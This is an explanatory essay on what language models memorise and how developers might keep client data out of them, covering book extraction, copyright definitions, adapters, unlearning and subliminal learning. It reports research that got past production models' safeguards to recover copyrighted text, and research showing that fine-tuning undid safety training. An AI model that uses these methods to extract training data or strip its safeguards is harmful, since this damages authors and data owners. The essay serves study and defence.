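OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Later research suggests that this is roughly right for most training text, but that models do store copies of some of it.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

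Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the researchers could extract 91% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. The average over the whole collection is therefore a poor guide to any particular book. As a check, the researchers tried books published after the models' training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

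Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get past these safeguards (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered almost word for word from each model, using the settings that worked best for it.

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
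|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

This book was unusually easy to extract. Across 11 books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less. All four models are more than a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still have it in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used only Haruki Murakami's novels to train three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of other authors' books. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the three models reproduced an average of 49% of the other authors' books, and the longest passages exceeded 460 words.

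The 49% figure calls for caution because Liu and colleagues counted any run of five matching words and combined 100 attempts at each excerpt. About three-quarters of the matching text came from runs of fewer than ten words. But their test of Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer published both before and after safety training, supports the same conclusion. The version without safety training reproduced up to 92% of a book by this measure. Safety training reduced the figure to between 10% and 25%, and training on Murakami raised it again to between 50% and 80%. In a separate test of the three commercial models, training on machine-written stories instead had little effect, so the extra training seems to have restored access to text the models already held.

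Alder's board minute would be much harder to extract than a famous novel, which is widely copied and quoted across the internet. Liu and colleagues extracted popular books more completely than obscure ones. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. The researchers trained a model three times over on a collection of mathematical documents, then gave it the start of 10,000 of them and ten attempts to continue each one. They recovered 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on the collection.

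A low extraction rate would not be enough to reassure Alder. A model that can't recite the minute might still use the limit, much as models in the forecasting experiment used their knowledge of later events.

### The training run that never happened

The direct way to find out what a model learned from a document, such as chardet's old code, is to retrain the model without it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) defines copyright protection in terms of a hypothetical training run of this kind.

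Cohen starts from a user who wants to avoid copying but can't tell whether a model's output resembles something in its training data. For any copyrighted work c, the comparison goes like this:

1. Take the training data and remove c, along with anything derived from it, such as copies, translations and parodies.
2. Train a model on what remains, in the same way as the real one.
3. Let the same user do the same job with this model, and ask how likely the finished product is to be substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work that the data never drew on.

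The user is β-blameless if that probability is at most β whichever work the developer leaves out. A blameless user may know the work from elsewhere or even own a copy. But someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back would get a copy in the imagined run too, so that user is not blameless.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying a protected work when they use the real model. Let τ be the probability of copying with the real model and τ₋c the probability in the imagined run without c. The definition then requires

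if τ₋c(c or another absent work) ≤ β for every c, then τ(any protected work) ≤ κ

Suppose a developer promises that κ is one in a thousand when β is one in a million. A copywriter who would copy once in ten million jobs in the imagined runs is blameless, since her rate is well below β. The developer has kept the promise if she copies once in 5,000 jobs with the real model, but the training method fails the definition if she copies once in 50, because the work's presence in the training data made the difference.

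No developer could retrain a large model once for every work in its data. Cohen therefore proves that a known technique, differential privacy, gives the guarantee without any retraining. It usually works by adding carefully measured noise during training, so that including or removing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If the data draws on N copyrighted works, the method is clean for

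κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Suppose there are 20,000 works, ε = 2 and, for simplicity, δ = 0. The multiplier is then 20,000 × e², or about 148,000. A user who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk must copy no more than once in 148 million uses in the imagined runs. This might be achievable, since Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can get β down to between one in a million and one in a billion.

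With 200,000 works and ε = 5, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk then needs a β of about 3 in a billion. A bestselling novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is hopeless. (Cohen's own figures for these two cases, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are looser than the formula allows.)

The guarantee also requires that at most one item in the training data derive from any given copyrighted work, because differential privacy limits the influence of one item at a time. Cohen thinks developers could prepare tens of thousands of items this carefully, at some expense, but not all the data for a large model. The method is therefore better suited to further training an existing model on a modest amount of data. Another problem is that nobody can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen suggests a simpler rule for damages,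 under which the model's provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data.

This definition would help Alder little because, like copyright, it doesn't protect a fact such as a bid limit. Differential privacy, the mathematics behind the definition, is more useful to Alder because it limits the influence of a document's facts as well as its wording. Suppose a model trained without the minute would recommend more than 40 million in 5% of runs. With ε = 2, a model trained with the minute could do so in at most 37%. That limit is much too loose for a bid, and it gets looser if several documents repeat the figure.

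### What near access-freeness misses

The idea of comparing a model with one that never saw the work goes back to Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Their standard, near access-freeness, compares the two models' answers to one prompt at a time. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every output y,

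p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

where "safe" is a model trained without that work. If the safe model would produce a certain poem by accident once in a trillion attempts, a model with k = 20 would produce it at most about once in a million.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, keeping each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. To answer a prompt, the software takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible output, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A poem that only one model has memorised should get a very low probability from the other.

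This limits only what the model writes. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still not violate copyright, as long as it never produced anything too similar to the works in that set. Differential privacy would rule out such a model.

Cohen found two ways a model can meet the standard and still reveal its training data. One is to leak a little at a time. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip. With k = 0.1, the real model may give one of the answers 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. If it favours "heads" whenever a certain bit of the training data is 1, about a thousand repetitions of the prompt would reveal that bit with 99% confidence. By doing this for each bit, a user could recover the whole dataset, even though every answer stayed within the limit.

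The other failure affects the two-model procedure. Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when someone enters that description. One of the two models gives the work a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Because the other gives it a tiny but nonzero probability, the work is the only possible answer after rescaling. The guarantee technically still holds, because it allows a different k for each prompt, but k is so large for this prompt that the guarantee is meaningless.

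Cohen calls a training method tainted if it lets users who know only a work's ideas obtain its text, whatever the dataset. Under fairly mild assumptions, a (κ, β)-clean method can't be tainted. The definition of cleanness avoids both failures because it applies to the user's finished product after any number of prompts, and allows for knowledge the user already had. Cohen built these counterexamples deliberately, though, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

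### Keeping the knowledge out, or putting it where it can come off

Developers have several ways to limit or remove what a model learned from particular data:

| Approach | What it removes | How to test removal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the data out | Whatever the filter catches | Search the data for leftovers and question the model | Labelling, and the loss of useful material |
| Separate adapter for each client | Everything learned from that client's files | Check that the shared weights have not changed | A training run per client, and no shared lessons |
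| Removable modules | Everything learned in the module | Compare results with the module on and off | A larger and slower model |
| Reserved parameters | Most of a subject | Test the subject, then try to reteach it | Slower training, and an early choice of subject |
| Unlearning | Often only the ability to show the knowledge | Test the subject before and after further training | Some general ability, and a risk that the knowledge returns |

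Leaving data out is the simplest option, but it is difficult to do accurately at the scale of the internet. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents. Only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. The advisory firm has a much easier job because it knows which folders hold its clients' papers, but if it keeps them all out of training, its agent learns nothing from past work.

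An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. In the common form called LoRA, the software calculates each adapted block of weights as

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

where W₀ is the frozen block, B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r is their width (called the rank) and α sets the strength of the change. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

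The firm could train one adapter on Alder's files and another on Birch's, and load each only for its own client. Without Alder's adapter, the model is exactly what it was before. Anyone can verify this by comparing the shared weights with a saved copy, which is a far stronger test than questioning the model. The barrier depends on loading the right adapter, so, like a document store, it needs accurate permissions. Shi and colleagues mention earlier research on using adapters to control access to data, but they tested larger modules.

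FlexOlmo, a system built by Shi and colleagues, is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains several interchangeable blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. They then trained seven more experts on separate collections, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, while keeping the public model frozen. A data owner could train an expert on its own machines and hand over only the finished weights.

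Removing an expert and its entry in the router removes what the model learned from that collection. Switching off the news expert made the model worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. That test showed the loss of a skill but didn't check whether the model still knew individual facts. The better reason for confidence is that no other expert trained on the news collection. One possible exception is an optional last step that tunes the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data, so a strict removal would have to skip that step or redo it.

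The complete model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Another version, with three experts, used 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model. Some of an expert's data can also leak while the expert is switched on. The researchers extracted 0.7% of the mathematical documents, and they recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so the design would suit a publisher or a group of hospitals better than a single client with a few hundred files.

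Shilov and colleagues confine knowledge of a subject to one part of an ordinary model by reserving some parameters for that subject before training. When a training text is about the subject, the software updates only the reserved parameters. When a text is clearly about something else, the software switches them off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the software sets the reserved parameters to zero.

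They tested this on biology, with a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish. This tolerance for labelling mistakes is the method's main advantage over filtering, where the model learns freely from anything the filter misses. But these models are tiny by current standards, and a subject as broad as biology is very different from one company's bid limit.

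### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it does badly on a chosen subject. A widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of unwanted text in a random direction while holding its representation of other text steady. The model then fails questions on the subject, but it may still hold the knowledge and have lost only the ability to use it.

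One way to check whether a model still holds knowledge in its weights is to retrain it on the subject and measure how quickly it recovers. Shilov and colleagues trained their models on biology text until each did as well as a model that had learned biology normally. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens. The model with reserved parameters needed 92 million, about the same as models that had never seen the biology articles. Most of the biology knowledge was therefore probably still in the RMU model's weights.

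Jin, Ma and colleagues tested whether knowledge returns during ordinary further training in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026). Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models that have already learned the unwanted subject. It copies the experts that the subject relies on most, trains the copies on the subject and the original experts on everything else, and then removes the copies. Some of the knowledge remains, so a light round of RMU follows.

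The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 83.2% correctly, and guessing would score about 25%. After 250 million tokens of standard training, the RMU model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, so the knowledge had almost completely returned. The REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

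REX may have been tested under easier conditions than this comparison suggests. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the special experts during the further training and removes them again before release, so these experts can absorb some of the returning knowledge. An outsider who trained the released model would not have the special experts.

For Alder, this kind of test matters more than reteaching. Alder's limit doesn't appear in textbooks, as biology does, so a model that has lost the figure can't relearn it from public text. The danger is that later training on something harmless will bring back a figure the firm thought it had removed. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Doshi and Stickland in which training on unrelated data did restore unlearned knowledge. These experiments all concerned broad subjects, and a single figure could behave differently. Until someone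 shows otherwise, the firm should assume that unlearning hides the limit without removing it, and retrain from a version of the model that predates Alder's files.

### Facts that survive in other documents

Removing a document from a model's training data does not remove what other documents reveal about its contents. Cooper and colleagues found a simple example of this in Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The model could still reproduce a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including Bible verses and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very probably learned elsewhere.

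A model can also learn part of a filtered subject from related material. Shilov and colleagues tried a weak filter, which removed only Wikipedia's biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million tokens to catch up on biology, compared with 92 million for the model trained with the strict one. The first model may have learned a little biology from the related articles, but the strict filter also deprived the second of useful knowledge in those other fields.

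Neither experiment tested whether a model could work out a fact that no remaining document states. Suppose the firm removes Alder's minute from its training data but keeps the three Project Larch records, which together reveal the limit. In the MemJoin tests, models connected records that were in their context. Connecting records through training may be harder, but the firm has no good reason to rely on that. Leaving out everything from Alder's matter would be safer.

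### Traits that pass through number lists

A model can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when it happens:

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
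2. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Students often named the teacher's animal far more than before, although no reader could have identified the animal from the numbers. But the effect was fragile. The researchers trained most students with LoRA adapters, and the result depended on the adapter's rank. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and it never occurred for dolphins. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all of the student's weights. They found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

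The effect also depended on using the same opening instruction in training and testing. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a model that favored wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when its usual opening instruction was present in both training and testing. The figure never exceeded 13.1% when the test had no opening instruction, or 19.9% when the instruction named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its opening instruction, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles.

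They conclude that subliminal learning is unstable and results from adapter settings and matching instructions. Their conclusion fits the open models they could examine. It is less certain for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

These experiments passed on a fondness for wolves and did not test whether a confidential number, such as a bid limit, could be passed on. But separate adapters for each client would use the kind of training in which the effect appears. Suppose a model trained on Alder's files writes practice valuations, and the firm removes every mention of Alder before using them to train Birch's adapter. Searching the valuations for names and figures could not rule out that Alder's files had shaped them. The firm can avoid the problem by training Birch's adapter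 only on text that no model exposed to Alder's material helped to write.
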